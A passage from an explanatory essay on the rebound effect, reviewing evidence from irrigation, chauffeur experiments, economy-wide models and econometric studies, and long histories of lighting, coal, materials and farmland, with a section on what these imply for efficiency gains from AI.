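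The new nozzles made each unit of pumped water more productive. Farmers paid for the energy to pump it but not for the water itself, and many had legal rights to pump more than they were using. They could now profitably grow crops that need more water, such as maize, and irrigate land they had left dry or fallow. The study's main weakness is that farmers chose when to convert. A farmer already planning to switch to maize had more reason to buy better sprinklers, so some of the extra pumping might have happened anyway. Pfeiffer and Lin used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but without random assignment they could not rule it out.

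Pumping is also an imperfect measure of the harm, because some of the water that a field doesn't use may return to the aquifer. The following numbers are invented:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Water pumped | 100 | 85 |
| Used by crops or evaporated | 70 | 80 |
| Returned to the aquifer | 30 | 5 |

A water meter would show the farmer pumping 15% less, but the aquifer now loses 80 units a year instead of 70. The crops are using water that used to seep back into the ground, where the farmer or a neighbour could pump it again. This is more of a problem when drip lines or sprinklers replace flooded furrows than it was in Kansas, where the new nozzles mainly reduced evaporation and drift.

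In "The paradox of irrigation efficiency" (*Science*, 2018), Grafton, Williams, Perry and colleagues concluded from evidence in several countries that more efficient irrigation rarely reduces water consumption across a river basin, even where it saves water on the farm. Subsidies for better equipment often increase consumption because they encourage farmers to expand. Grafton and colleagues therefore wanted governments to measure how much water leaves the basin and to limit total extraction, as one district in Kansas later did with some success.

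### Chauffeurs as a stand-in for driverless cars

The studies so far concern savings of fuel, electricity or water. A driverless car mainly saves the driver's time and attention, so it is a better parallel to the labour-saving uses of AI. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao, Circella and colleagues (2018) simulated one by giving each of 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the participant's own car and could take them anywhere, collect their children or run errands without them. The participants' cars covered 83% more miles that week than in the weeks before and after.

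In *Glimpse of the Future* (2022), Harb and colleagues repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. Vehicle miles rose by 60%, and over half of the increase came from trips the chauffeur drove alone. The households made 70% fewer trips by public transport.

These samples are tiny, and the participants volunteered. With a free chauffeur for only a week, people may have saved up errands or visited distant friends. Someone who had to pay for a driverless car would probably use it less. But a week is too short for anyone to move further from work, which might add more miles than all the errands. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The empty trips are still informative, because a human driver can't send the car home to avoid paying for parking, so no study of petrol prices could have measured this kind of use.

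A rebound percentage can't be calculated here, because a chauffeur saves no fuel. At the same fuel use per mile, driving 60% more miles would take 60% more fuel, and cars would have to use 37.5% less fuel per mile to cancel the increase.

*The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (Henao and Marshall, 2019) studied paying customers of ride-hailing services such as Uber. Henao worked as a driver in the Denver area, recorded 416 rides and asked passengers how they would otherwise have travelled. The rides led to about 83% more vehicle miles than the alternatives would have. Some passengers would have walked, cycled, taken a bus or stayed at home, and the car also covered many miles without a passenger. The study covered only one driver in one city, and passengers may not have known what they would have done instead. Robotaxis also have to drive empty between passengers, although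 a large fleet might keep those distances shorter.

### Why the results differ

Saturation explains much of the contrast between appliances, since only the air conditioners could run for longer. Davis and colleagues note that air conditioning also has more substitutes. People can open a window, use a fan or wear lighter clothes when it is expensive, and stop doing so when it gets cheaper. A family without a refrigerator would have to change what it eats to keep its food fresh.

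Another difference is that a better engine saves only fuel, while a chauffeur removes most of the time and effort of driving, which for many people is a larger burden than paying for fuel. The jump in mileage is therefore consistent with the modest estimates of rebound from fuel efficiency, since the chauffeur reduced the total burden of a trip much more.

Local conditions also matter. Gillingham and colleagues cite a German estimate of 0.46 for driving, higher than those from the United States. Germany has more expensive petrol and better public transport, so drivers there have more reason and more opportunity to switch between the car and the train. The estimates they collected from developing countries mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.4, much like those from richer countries, although one would expect a stronger response where people have more unmet needs. They warn that nearly all of the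 developing-country studies have poor data.

Kansas farmers differ from the households because they sell what they produce. A household eventually has enough cool air, but a farmer can sell more maize at nearly the same price because one farm is too small to affect the market. Land, equipment and pumping rights limit how much the farmer produces. Companies that adopt AI are also producers, and those with small market shares may be able to expand in the same way, even if their industry hardly grows.

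### Effects outside the sample

A household's electricity bill does not show how the family spent the money it saved. In Mexico, a new refrigerator saved 132 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $13 at the middle tariff of 9.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Anything the family bought with that money took some energy to produce. Gillingham and colleagues report that most recent studies estimate this indirect rebound at 5–15%. Those studies generally combine household spending data with the average energy content of different goods, because nobody has followed the same families from the efficiency gain through all their later purchases.

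Comparisons between groups can also miss effects that work through markets. If millions of efficient cars lowered the price of oil and every driver in Texas drove 1% more in response, West and colleagues would find the increase on both sides of the 18-mile-per-gallon line, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Similarly, if better irrigation in Kansas led to a larger maize harvest and slightly lower prices, farmers elsewhere might plant less and use less water, but a study of Kansas wells would not record it.

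The Mexican study also left out new users, because it followed only households that already had an appliance to trade in. About half of all refrigerators sold in Mexico at the time went to first-time buyers. If lower running costs persuaded more families to buy a refrigerator or an air conditioner, those families would have added to the country's electricity use without being counted in the study.

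## Estimates of rebound for whole economies

Economists study whole economies to include effects that spread from one market to another. They usually use one of two methods. Some raise energy efficiency in a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates all of an economy's markets at once. Others search a country's past statistics for unexpected falls in energy use and trace what happened next.

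Both methods tend to give higher figures than studies of single services. The OECD's *The rebound effect in road transport*, which pools 1,138 estimates, puts direct rebound at about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. For households, direct and indirect rebound together average roughly 41–52% across 43 studies. Many estimates for whole economies are between 50% and 100%.

### How an efficiency gain spreads through a model

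A general equilibrium model starts from a table of who paid whom in one year, covering industries, households, government and foreign trade. The modeller adds equations for how each group responds to prices, and a computer finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. To estimate rebound, the modeller runs the model with and without an efficiency gain and compares energy use.

If every producer needs 5% less energy for the same output, a steelmaker whose energy bill is a fifth of its costs can make steel about 1% more cheaply, so it sells more at home and abroad. Carmakers pay less for steel and can cut their prices. Firms compete for workers, wages rise and households spend the extra income. Lower demand for electricity also reduces its price, so other customers use more. Power companies may then build fewer new plants, which eventually pushes the price back up and reduces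 rebound. *The Energy Efficiency Rebound Effect in General Equilibrium* sorts these market-wide effects into four channels: the mix of goods produced, energy prices, labour supply and growth.

The same efficiency gain can have very different effects in different economies. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies, including models of the UK and Scotland that both assumed a 5% efficiency gain in all production. Rebound for electricity was 27% in the UK but 131% in Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper Scottish generation leads to more exports. Those exports probably replace some English generation, so backfire in Scotland does not imply backfire across Britain. Similarly, in a model of German industry, efficient German factories took business from foreign competitors, and rebound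 was smaller globally than within Germany.

Rebound estimates also depend on assumptions about labour supply. In the UK model, rebound for electricity was 21% when labour supply could not respond to higher wages and 47% when it could.

### Substituting energy for other inputs

The most influential assumption is usually how easily firms can replace labour, capital and materials with energy. A chemical plant, for example, might run at a higher temperature to save labour by finishing each batch sooner, or to use poorer raw materials. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their energy use relative to other inputs when the relative price of energy falls by 1%.

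Stern gives a formula for the simple growth model that Saunders used, in which the price of energy is fixed:

short-run rebound = elasticity of substitution ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

The table assumes that energy is 10% of costs and labour is 60%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% efficiency gain leads firms to use 0.5% more energy services relative to other inputs, which cancels half of the expected saving. Cheaper energy services also raise output a little, which brings rebound to 56%. In the long run firms add capital, and rebound rises by another 5 or 6 percentage points.

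| Elasticity of substitution | Short-run rebound | Long-run rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 106% |
| 1.0 | 111% | 117% |

An elasticity of 0.25 therefore gives modest rebound, and anything above 0.9 gives backfire even in the short run. Economists disagree on the right value. Stern cites research that puts it between 0.6 and 1. Derek Lemoine used estimates with a median of 0.25 in a general equilibrium model with many industries and calculated a rebound of 38%. The UK Energy Research Centre reviewed more than 200 studies of the elasticity and called the literature "confused and inconclusive", according to the Rocky Mountain Institute's *The "Rebound Effect"* (2011).

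The table of payments behind a general equilibrium model can't show how firms' purchases would change with prices, because it records purchases at only one set of prices. The modeller has to take this elasticity from other studies or choose a plausible number. In a model of Spain, the main estimate of rebound was 87%, but changing the assumptions gave estimates from 15% to 230%. For Italy, the main estimate was 21% and the range was 5% to 210%.

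Nearly all of these models also treat the efficiency gain as free. Only one of the 21 general equilibrium studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed included the cost of better equipment in its main estimate. The others may therefore overstate rebound for improvements that people have to pay for, such as insulation.

### Inferring rebound from past data

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to estimate rebound without choosing an elasticity. They used US data on energy use, energy prices and gross domestic product (GDP), monthly from 1992 to 2016 and quarterly from 1973 to 2016. Recessions and oil prices also affect energy use, so instead of comparing energy use before and after an efficiency gain, they looked for changes that neither could explain.

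They first fitted equations that predict each of the three quantities from recent values of all three. The predictions are never exactly right. If Americans use 2% less energy in a month than predicted, the cause might be an unexpected slump, a jump in prices, something specific to energy, or all three at once.

To separate these causes, Bruns and colleagues used independent component analysis, a statistical technique that can also separate two voices recorded by two microphones. It breaks the prediction errors down into underlying disturbances, or "shocks", that are independent of one another. It works only if no more than one of the shocks follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), because there are countless equally good ways to separate a mixture of normal shocks. The technique does not show what each shock represents, so Bruns and colleagues assumed that the one with the largest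 immediate effect on energy use was a change in energy efficiency.

Finally, they used the equations to trace energy use after such a shock. In one version with monthly data, a typical shock lowered energy use by 1.68% at first. A year later, energy use was about 0.37% lower than it would have been without the shock, a rebound of 78%. The table shows the range across four statistical methods.

| Years after the efficiency gain | Rebound, monthly data (1992–2016) | Rebound, quarterly data (1973–2016) |
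|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76–90% | 59–63% |
| 2 | 91–99% | 88–90% |
| 4 | 99–101% | 108–117% |
| 6 | 99–101% | 112–124% |

The quarterly figures suggest backfire but are imprecise. For one of the four methods, the 90% confidence interval after four years runs from 81% to 138%. Even if rebound eventually reaches 100%, the efficiency gain still saves energy in the first few years and so reduces cumulative emissions.

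This approach lets prices and output adjust freely, which is a big advantage over studies that hold them fixed. But the results don't explain why energy use recovers. After an efficiency shock, GDP rose slightly and energy prices fell slightly, as theory predicts, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero for most of the period.

#### Is the shock really an efficiency gain?

Bruns and colleagues identified their shock as whatever changed energy use independently of GDP and energy prices. A mild winter would also qualify. People burn less gas for a month or two and then return to normal, which would appear as 100% rebound. Bruns and colleagues removed the regular seasonal pattern from their data, but their equations contain no variable for unusual weather. Weather alone can't explain why energy use takes two years or more to recover. But if the shocks mix weather with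 real efficiency gains, the estimates will be closer to 100% than the true figure. Stern, one of the three authors, has acknowledged that it is easy to question whether the study identified an efficiency improvement.

The method also misses any rebound that happens immediately. If a carmaker puts a more efficient engine into a heavier car, part of the saving never appears in the data. In an example from Bruns and colleagues, true rebound is 50%, but a quarter of the efficiency gain is hidden in this way, so measured rebound is only 33%. This error shrinks as true rebound approaches 100%.

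#### Later estimates

Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the UK as well as the United States. For each country, they condensed 41 to 56 other economic series, such as unemployment, exchange rates and producer prices, into two summary variables and added these to the equations. Rebound after two years ranged from 78% to 101%, and every country's confidence interval included 100%.

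The extra variables make it less likely that some overlooked economic change explains the result. But the European data cover less than twelve years, and tests could not rule out that more than one of the shocks was normally distributed. If so, the technique may not separate the shocks reliably, though a more conventional method gave similar results. The European energy measure also counted only fossil fuels, so a switch from gas to wind power could look like an efficiency gain.

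Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, allowed the relationships between energy use, prices and economic activity to change over time. Rebound was again close to 100% within about three years. It was highest in the 1990s, when the monthly estimates imply backfire.

These studies agree closely, but they are not independent. Bruns, Moneta and Stern worked on two of them, and all three infer efficiency gains from unexplained changes in energy use. If that method is poor, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

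### The 2021 review

Brockway and colleagues found 21 general equilibrium studies and 12 that used other methods. They considered the studies too few and their methods too varied for a formal meta-analysis, so the averages below are only a rough guide.

| Method | Studies | Main estimates of rebound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium models | 21 | Mostly 20–90%, with some above 100% | 58% |
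| Other macroeconomic models | 4 | 38–102% | 62% |
| Econometric analysis of past data | 4 | −36% to 208% | 104% |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 30–77% | 46% |

Thirteen of the 21 general equilibrium studies put rebound at about 50% or more and, by the reviewers' count, so did 10 of the 12 others. One study used two methods and appears twice in these totals. Brockway and colleagues concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings.

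The econometric average is the least informative because the estimates behind it vary so much. In one study, rebound was estimated at 13% in the United States and the UK but 208% in China. In another, estimates for 40 countries ranged from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues call implausible.

A third study, by Adetutu and colleagues, estimated rebound at 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run, meaning that efficiency eventually saves more energy than expected. Stern traced this reversal to the form of the equation, which makes the long-run effect of efficiency about 13 times the short-run effect. An initial saving of 10% of the expected amount therefore grows to about 136%, and the equation could not have shown energy use bouncing back over time, whatever the data.

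Growth accounting probably underestimates rebound. These studies treat the fall in energy used per dollar of GDP as the efficiency gain and count only the energy used by the resulting growth as rebound. If firms respond to efficient machines by substituting energy for labour, energy use per dollar falls by less, and the studies miss this part of the rebound. In the simple growth model above, with an elasticity of 0.7, this substitution accounts for 70 percentage points of the short-run rebound and growth for only 8.

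Brockway and colleagues gave particular weight to two studies. One, by Bruns and colleagues, estimated that almost all of the expected energy saving would be lost to rebound. The other, by Terry Barker and colleagues, simulated a set of energy efficiency policies from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and estimated a global rebound of 52% by 2030, which would leave about half of the saving. Barker's model used relationships estimated from past data and did not assume perfectly competitive markets.

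### What energy scenarios leave out

Brockway and colleagues examined 17 scenarios for future energy use that help governments plan climate policy. The energy used per dollar of world GDP had fallen by an average of 1.2% a year since 1971. In the scenarios, it falls by about 2.5% a year between 2020 and 2030, a rate the world had reached in only 4 of the previous 47 years.

Large rebound would make such a fall harder to achieve, but the models behind the scenarios include only some of its causes:

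- The energy models of the IEA, BP, Shell and the US Energy Information Administration include direct rebound for at least some services and the effect of lower energy prices. They take economic growth as given, so efficiency cannot speed it up, and they leave out the spending of saved money on other goods.
- Two of the four climate-economy models in the review, IMAGE and GCAM, also take growth as given.
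- The other two, MESSAGE-GLOBIOM and REMIND-MAgPIE, do include growth. But they represent all non-energy production as a single good, so consumers cannot switch to goods that take more energy to make. Their elasticities of substitution, between 0.2 and 0.5, are also below the range that Stern cites.

In 2012, the IEA assumed a total rebound of 10%, far below most of the estimates in the review, and it did not mention the assumption in later editions of its outlook.

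The scenarios may not be as far wrong as this suggests. Many of their efficiency gains are responses to higher energy or carbon prices, and Brockway and colleagues accept that such gains may cause less rebound than the free improvements in most of the studies they reviewed. If a factory buys better motors because of a carbon tax, its energy bill may not fall.

### The dispute over large rebound

Researchers were arguing about these numbers long before the recent econometric studies. In December 2010, *The New Yorker* published an article by David Owen that blamed efficiency for much of the growth in refrigeration and air conditioning. Two months later, the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organisation, published a literature review called *Energy Emergence*. According to the institute's *FAQ* on the review, rebound offsets about a quarter to a third of the savings from consumer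 efficiency in rich countries and 30–50% or more across a national economy. The institute considered backfire possible but "by no means the norm".

The Rocky Mountain Institute, which promotes energy efficiency, collected the objections. The economist James Barrett pointed out that as American air conditioning grew, real income per person rose by 30%, homes became 16% larger and central air conditioning doubled, while the average central air conditioner became only 11.5% more efficient. People would have bought more cooling anyway, and would have used even more electricity without the efficiency gain.

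Barrett's objection answers Owen well but is weaker against Bruns and colleagues, who separated efficiency shocks from changes in GDP. In the economist Rob Hart's model, consumers move towards energy-intensive goods partly because they are richer and partly because efficiency has made those goods cheaper. He estimated a rebound of 50% and attributed the rest of the shift to income.

Amory Lovins, the Rocky Mountain Institute's chief scientist, cited the period from 1977 to 1985, when US GDP rose by 27% while oil use fell by 17%. But oil prices rose sharply in the middle of this period, which gave people a reason to use less oil however efficient their cars were. As evidence about rebound, his example has the same weakness as Owen's account of air conditioning.

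Jonathan Koomey, a senior fellow at the same institute, argued that spending the saved money on other things could cause a rebound of at most 6–8%, because energy made up only that share of GDP. This is a reasonable estimate for one channel, but it leaves out firms that substitute energy for other inputs, a channel Koomey said he had not yet figured out. If the econometric estimates are even roughly right, other channels must be much larger than re-spending.

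Most general equilibrium studies are still open to the complaint that they are circular, because a modeller who assumes easy substitution will find large rebound. The complaint also applies to Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin's well-known estimate of 102% rebound for the United States. Stern considers their work probably the most credible calibration of such a model, but he notes that a fall in the price of energy-using equipment always raises energy use in their model, whatever numbers they put in. Much of the result therefore comes from the model's design. Bruns and colleagues avoid this problem but rely on an unexplained residual.

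Koomey and Danny Cullenward separately disputed the data behind Harry Saunders's estimates of large long-run rebound in 30 US industries. They objected that the estimates relied on national average energy prices, which many firms did not pay. In his reply, *Rebound Critics Misfire*, Saunders argued that the estimates depend on changes in prices, not their level. Commercial gas prices in California had closely tracked the national average for 48 years, with a correlation of 0.98. Industrial electricity prices matched less well, but electricity was under a fifth of industrial energy use in the two states he checked.

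Saunders's reply makes a large error less likely, but he could not repeat the analysis with regional prices because the other data he needed do not exist by region. Cullenward and Koomey did not show that better prices would lower the estimates. Stern adds that Saunders's study covers only direct rebound, so even perfect data would not settle the size of economy-wide rebound.

Koomey also challenged those who believed in very large rebound to prove it: "Bring us a black swan!" Nobody has yet proved backfire convincingly. The econometric estimates cluster around 100%, and their confidence intervals extend to both sides. They are better evidence against the view that economy-wide rebound is negligible, and a figure as low as the IEA's 10% is now hard to defend. Gillingham and colleagues, who put the ceiling at 60%, relied partly on Barker's work and wrote before most of these studies. Sorrell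 has moved somewhat toward higher estimates. In 2009 he found too little evidence to say whether backfire was common, and twelve years later he co-wrote the review that put rebound above half. Stern still says that there is no definitive answer.

### From energy efficiency to AI

All the general equilibrium studies in the review modelled what Brockway and colleagues call "pure" energy efficiency improvements, which leave the productivity of labour and other inputs unchanged. Bruns and colleagues likewise count only efficiency gains unrelated to improvements in labour productivity. Stern warned that rebound might be "quite different" for efficiency gains that come with general productivity growth, in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?* (2021), a blog post with the same title as the five-country study.

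The estimates are therefore most relevant when AI only saves energy, for example by running a factory's boilers better. Even then, they describe a typical improvement across the economy, and the rebound from gains in a particular industry could differ a lot. In Lemoine's model, rebound was 28% for efficiency gains outside the energy sector and 80% for gains within it, so rebound could be higher when AI helps run power stations or refineries.

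When a technology saves labour as well as energy, Brockway and colleagues expect larger rebound because output grows more. The Breakthrough Institute illustrates this with figures from Lovins. Office workers cost about 100 times as much as the energy their offices use, so making them 1% more productive is worth as much as eliminating the energy bill. The institute concludes that very large rebound or backfire is likely to be the norm in such cases. The percentages are large partly because, as described earlier, they compare a large increase in output with a small expected saving, but total energy use can still rise.

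Bruns and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on labour-saving technology. Besides the efficiency shock, they identified a GDP shock, which would include improvements in labour productivity. It raised energy use in the long run, but by much less than it raised GDP. In Saunders's growth model, energy use and GDP rise equally, but the model holds the price of energy fixed. In the US data, the GDP shock also raised energy prices, which gave people a reason to use less energy. The comparison is imperfect because a GDP shock can also be a recovery from a recession or an increase in population.

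Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In two studies that Brockway and colleagues cite, countries with 1% more income per person used more energy per person, by about 0.7% in one study and 0.9% in the other. If AI raised incomes by 10% and this pattern held, energy use would rise by about 7–9%. To keep total energy use unchanged, AI would then have to save about 6–8% of the economy's energy after rebound. With a rebound of 50%, the expected saving would have to be about 13–16%, and with a rebound of 100% no efficiency gain would be enough. Growth led by AI may need more or less energy than past growth, depending on what people produce and buy with the extra income.

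## Long historical records of cheaper light, materials and food

Bruns and colleagues followed energy use for only six years after an efficiency gain. When a good gets cheaper for a century, people have time to find new uses for it and to rebuild their homes and factories around it. Light, steel, cloth and grain all got cheaper for that long, so their histories are the closest precedent for a broad fall in production costs. Use of all four grew enormously, but incomes and populations grew too, so these records don't isolate the cause.

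### Light

In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) reconstructed three centuries of British lighting prices and consumption from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. They measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt bulb about 700, so the bulb produces about 700 lumen-hours in an hour. The table shows their figures, with money in pounds at 2000 prices. The last column is calculated from the other three.

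| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours per person | Spending on light as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |

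The first half of the nineteenth century comes closest to isolating the effect of price, because average income fell slightly while the price of light dropped by two-thirds. Light use per person rose to about twelve times its earlier level. But the new gas lamps were also more pleasant than candles and less likely to start fires, so price was not the only change.

Fouquet and Pearson estimated the elasticity of demand for light over overlapping fifty-year periods. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s and peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, as gas reached the middle classes and kerosene reached poorer households. It fell below 1 around 1900 and has since stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. The response to income changed even more. In the 1890s, a 10% rise in income increased the use of light by about 33%, compared with 2% a century later. They suggest that a little light only helped people finish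 their chores, while better light let them work, study and meet friends after dark. Once those habits were established, further price cuts mattered less.

These estimates suggest that, other things being equal, more efficient lamps increased the energy used for lighting in the nineteenth century and reduced it in the twentieth. The early figures are shaky. Between 1750 and 1800 the price of light nearly halved and use per person fell, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 1.2. For periods around 1850–1870, the method implied that people bought much less light as they got richer, and Fouquet and Pearson left those results out. They concede that the elasticities may be artefacts of the method, but the table shows the broad pattern without any statistical analysis.

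#### A constant share of income?

*The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) proposed a simpler rule. It combined the British history with recent data from other countries and found that people everywhere had spent about 0.72% of GDP on light, whether they burned tallow or used fluorescent tubes. This implies price and income elasticities of about 1. If the rule held exactly, a more efficient lamp would save no energy.

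The rule fits 17 data points very well, but light per person varies 230,000-fold across them, so even large departures from the rule look small. Tsao and colleagues give a range of 0.39–1.30% for the share, and their figures for Britain imply that it fell from about 2% in 1900 to 0.3% in 2000. With that much variation, the rule can't predict the effect of a new kind of lamp, which might change energy use by a factor of two.

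Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) soon provided a test. According to Singer, in *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*, Tsao saw little reason to expect people to respond differently this time. But in American homes and commercial buildings, electricity use for lighting fell by more than half in ten years, as Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024), in *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, estimated for the Department of Energy:

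| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDs as a share of installed lights | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Average watts per light | 45 | 37 | 23 |
| Electricity for lighting (billion kWh) | 524 | 386 | 244 |

Lee and colleagues based their estimate for homes on hours of use from a 2012 study, so it would miss people leaving their lights on for longer. But to cancel the saving, households would have had to use each light more than twice as long in 2020 as they assumed, so backfire in these buildings is very unlikely.

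Demand for outdoor lighting, which their figures exclude, may be less saturated. Satellite data reported by Big Think show artificial sky brightness rising by 34% worldwide between 2014 and 2022. Electricity use may not have risen, since LEDs give more light per unit of electricity. Price still matters outdoors. Inside Lighting (2026) attributes a rapid dimming of European nights to energy costs.

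### British coal after Jevons

Jevons was right for about ninety years that Britain's coal use would rise. He calculated that if growth continued at 3.5% a year, Britain would need 2,607 million tons in 1961, up from 84 million in 1861, and argued that such growth could not last. Output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, about a third of which was exported or fuelled ships. Britain's own consumption peaked in 1956 at about 220 million tonnes and had fallen to a few million by 2024, when the last coal-fired power station closed.

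More efficient use of coal accounts for little of that collapse. Oil replaced coal in ships and trains, natural gas replaced it in homes and later in power stations, and heavy industry shrank. Governments restricted smoke from 1956 and eventually taxed carbon. Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute but thought the supply too limited. Worldwide, coal use reached a record of about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024. So a country can stop using a resource after a long period of growth, but the British case is not evidence that greater efficiency alone will eventually cause this.

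### Metals, chemicals and transport

*Can Efficiency Improvements Reduce Resource Consumption?* (Dahmus, 2014) compares the growth of efficiency and output in ten activities: making pig iron, aluminium and nitrogen fertiliser, generating electricity from coal, oil and gas, moving rail freight, flying, driving and running home refrigerators. Over the full periods, output grew faster than efficiency in all ten, so resource use rose. In aluminium production, energy efficiency improved by about 1.2% a year while output grew by 9.8%. The gap was much smaller for rail freight, at 2.0% and 2.5%, so slightly faster efficiency gains or slightly slower output growth would have reversed the result.

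Efficiency did improve as fast as output grew, or faster, in some shorter periods of about a decade. Dahmus traced these periods to efficiency mandates, pressure from high prices and upheaval within an industry. Refrigerators show the effect of mandates. A typical new American model used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the early 1970s and about 500 after federal standards tightened in 2001. People bought larger refrigerators and more of them, but not nearly enough to offset the savings.

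These comparisons show that ordinary technical progress has rarely been fast enough to reduce resource use in a growing industry, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth in output. Demand for aluminium came largely from new products such as aircraft and drinks cans, and cheaper smelting was only one reason those products spread.

Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, worked out how fast it would have to be. Let k be the annual percentage fall in the material needed for a given function, such as storing a page of text, and assume that the price falls at the same rate. If income per person grows by g, population by n and the elasticity of demand is e, total material use falls only if:

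k > e(k + g) + n

With k at 5%, e at 0.5 and n at 1%, material use falls as long as income per person grows by less than 3% a year. If the elasticity e is 1 or more, material use cannot fall in a growing economy, however fast the technology improves.

Magee and Devezas tested 57 products, and none met the condition. Memory chips fell far short of it, although their price fell by about 36% a year from 1972 to 2007, because output grew by about 83% a year. But Magee and Devezas inferred material savings from falling prices instead of measuring the materials used, and a product can also get cheaper because its factory needs fewer workers. Their test therefore shows only whether output grew faster than the price fell, which is true of any industry with rising sales revenue. Forty of the products were chemicals and metals with data ending by 1972, mostly from the post-war boom. Magee and Devezas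 also assume that people respond equally to income and price, which was clearly untrue of Victorian lighting.

Their second test is more convincing because it uses actual quantities. World use fell between 1960 and 2010 for only six of 69 materials. Governments had restricted four of them (asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium) because they are toxic. The other two were wool and tellurium. Synthetic fibres replaced wool, and their use grew by far more than wool use fell. Silicon use rose by 345% from about 1970, even though each transistor needed far less silicon. GDP grew faster, by 472%. Materials efficiency probably helped to limit the growth in silicon use, but it did not produce a clear fall in the use of any of the 69 materials.

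### Food and land

The longest debate about this question concerns agriculture. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped start the Green Revolution, argued that higher yields save forests because farmers can grow the same food on less land. He calculated that the world would have needed over a billion extra hectares to grow the cereal harvest of 2000 with the yields of 1950.

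The opposing view is that higher yields make farming more profitable, so farmers clear more land. *Agricultural Technologies and Tropical Deforestation* (Angelsen and Kaimowitz, 2001) collects examples. For instance, soybean varieties bred for the tropics opened the savannahs of central Brazil to large farms. Soy later spread into the Amazon, until traders agreed to a moratorium on buying soy grown on newly cleared forest land.

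Borlaug's calculation exaggerates the land saved because it holds the harvest fixed. Without better crops, food would have cost more, people would have eaten less grain and farmers would have tried harder to raise yields in other ways. Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues (2013) allowed for these responses in *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares from being brought into agricultural production*. Using a general equilibrium model, they estimated that without the yield gains from crop breeding in developing countries since 1965, world cropland in 2004 would have been 17.9–26.7 million hectares (between 1% and 2%) larger. Most of the extra cropland would have replaced pasture, and only about 2 million hectares would have replaced forest.

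The two numbers are not quite comparable, because Borlaug counted every source of higher yields, including fertiliser and irrigation. Still, Borlaug was right that higher yields spared land, though they spared much less than he estimated. Stevenson and colleagues also thought that the hunger caused by higher food prices would have mattered far more than the land lost to farming.

#### Local and global demand

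The effect on land depends on where farmers sell. If a region consumes its own grain, a larger harvest soon lowers the local price, because people eat only slightly more when food is cheap. Farmers then need less land. If they can export, the price barely moves, so they have good reason to plough more land. Their exports displace grain grown elsewhere, so the total effect depends on how much land farmers there stop using.

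Suppose a region has 10 million hectares of grain and raises its yield from 1.6 to 2 tonnes per hectare. If it trades with nobody, it might need only 17 million tonnes, up from 16 million, and could grow them on 8.5 million hectares. If it exports, its farmers might expand to 14 million hectares and harvest 12 million tonnes more than before. Say people eat 2 million tonnes of that and farmers elsewhere grow 10 million tonnes less. These numbers are invented, but they show why the yield elsewhere matters:

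| Market | Change in the region (million hectares) | Change elsewhere | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Global, other farms yield 4 tonnes per hectare | +4 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Global, other farms yield 2 tonnes per hectare | +4 | −5 | −1 |

In *Global market integration increases likelihood that a future African Green Revolution could increase crop land use and CO2 emissions*, Hertel, Ramankutty and Baldos (2014) found that the Green Revolution in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East had reduced cropland use and emissions compared with a world without it. A similar revolution in Africa might increase both for some decades if African farmers sold into an integrated world market. African yields are low and farmers there could still clear a lot of land, so African exports would replace crops grown on fewer hectares elsewhere. If the yield gains continued for long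 enough, they would eventually save land.

This also helps to reconcile the models with national statistics. Rudel and colleagues (2009), in *Agricultural intensification and changes in cultivated areas, 1970–2005*, found that cropland had generally not shrunk in countries where yields rose. Hertel and colleagues reply that such comparisons leave out the land saved abroad and can't show how much more farmers would have ploughed without the higher yields. The reply is sound, but it relies on a model to estimate what would have happened without them. Hectares are also not interchangeable, so an abandoned wheat field in Europe does not make up for a cleared rainforest, even if total cropland falls.

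### Saturating demand

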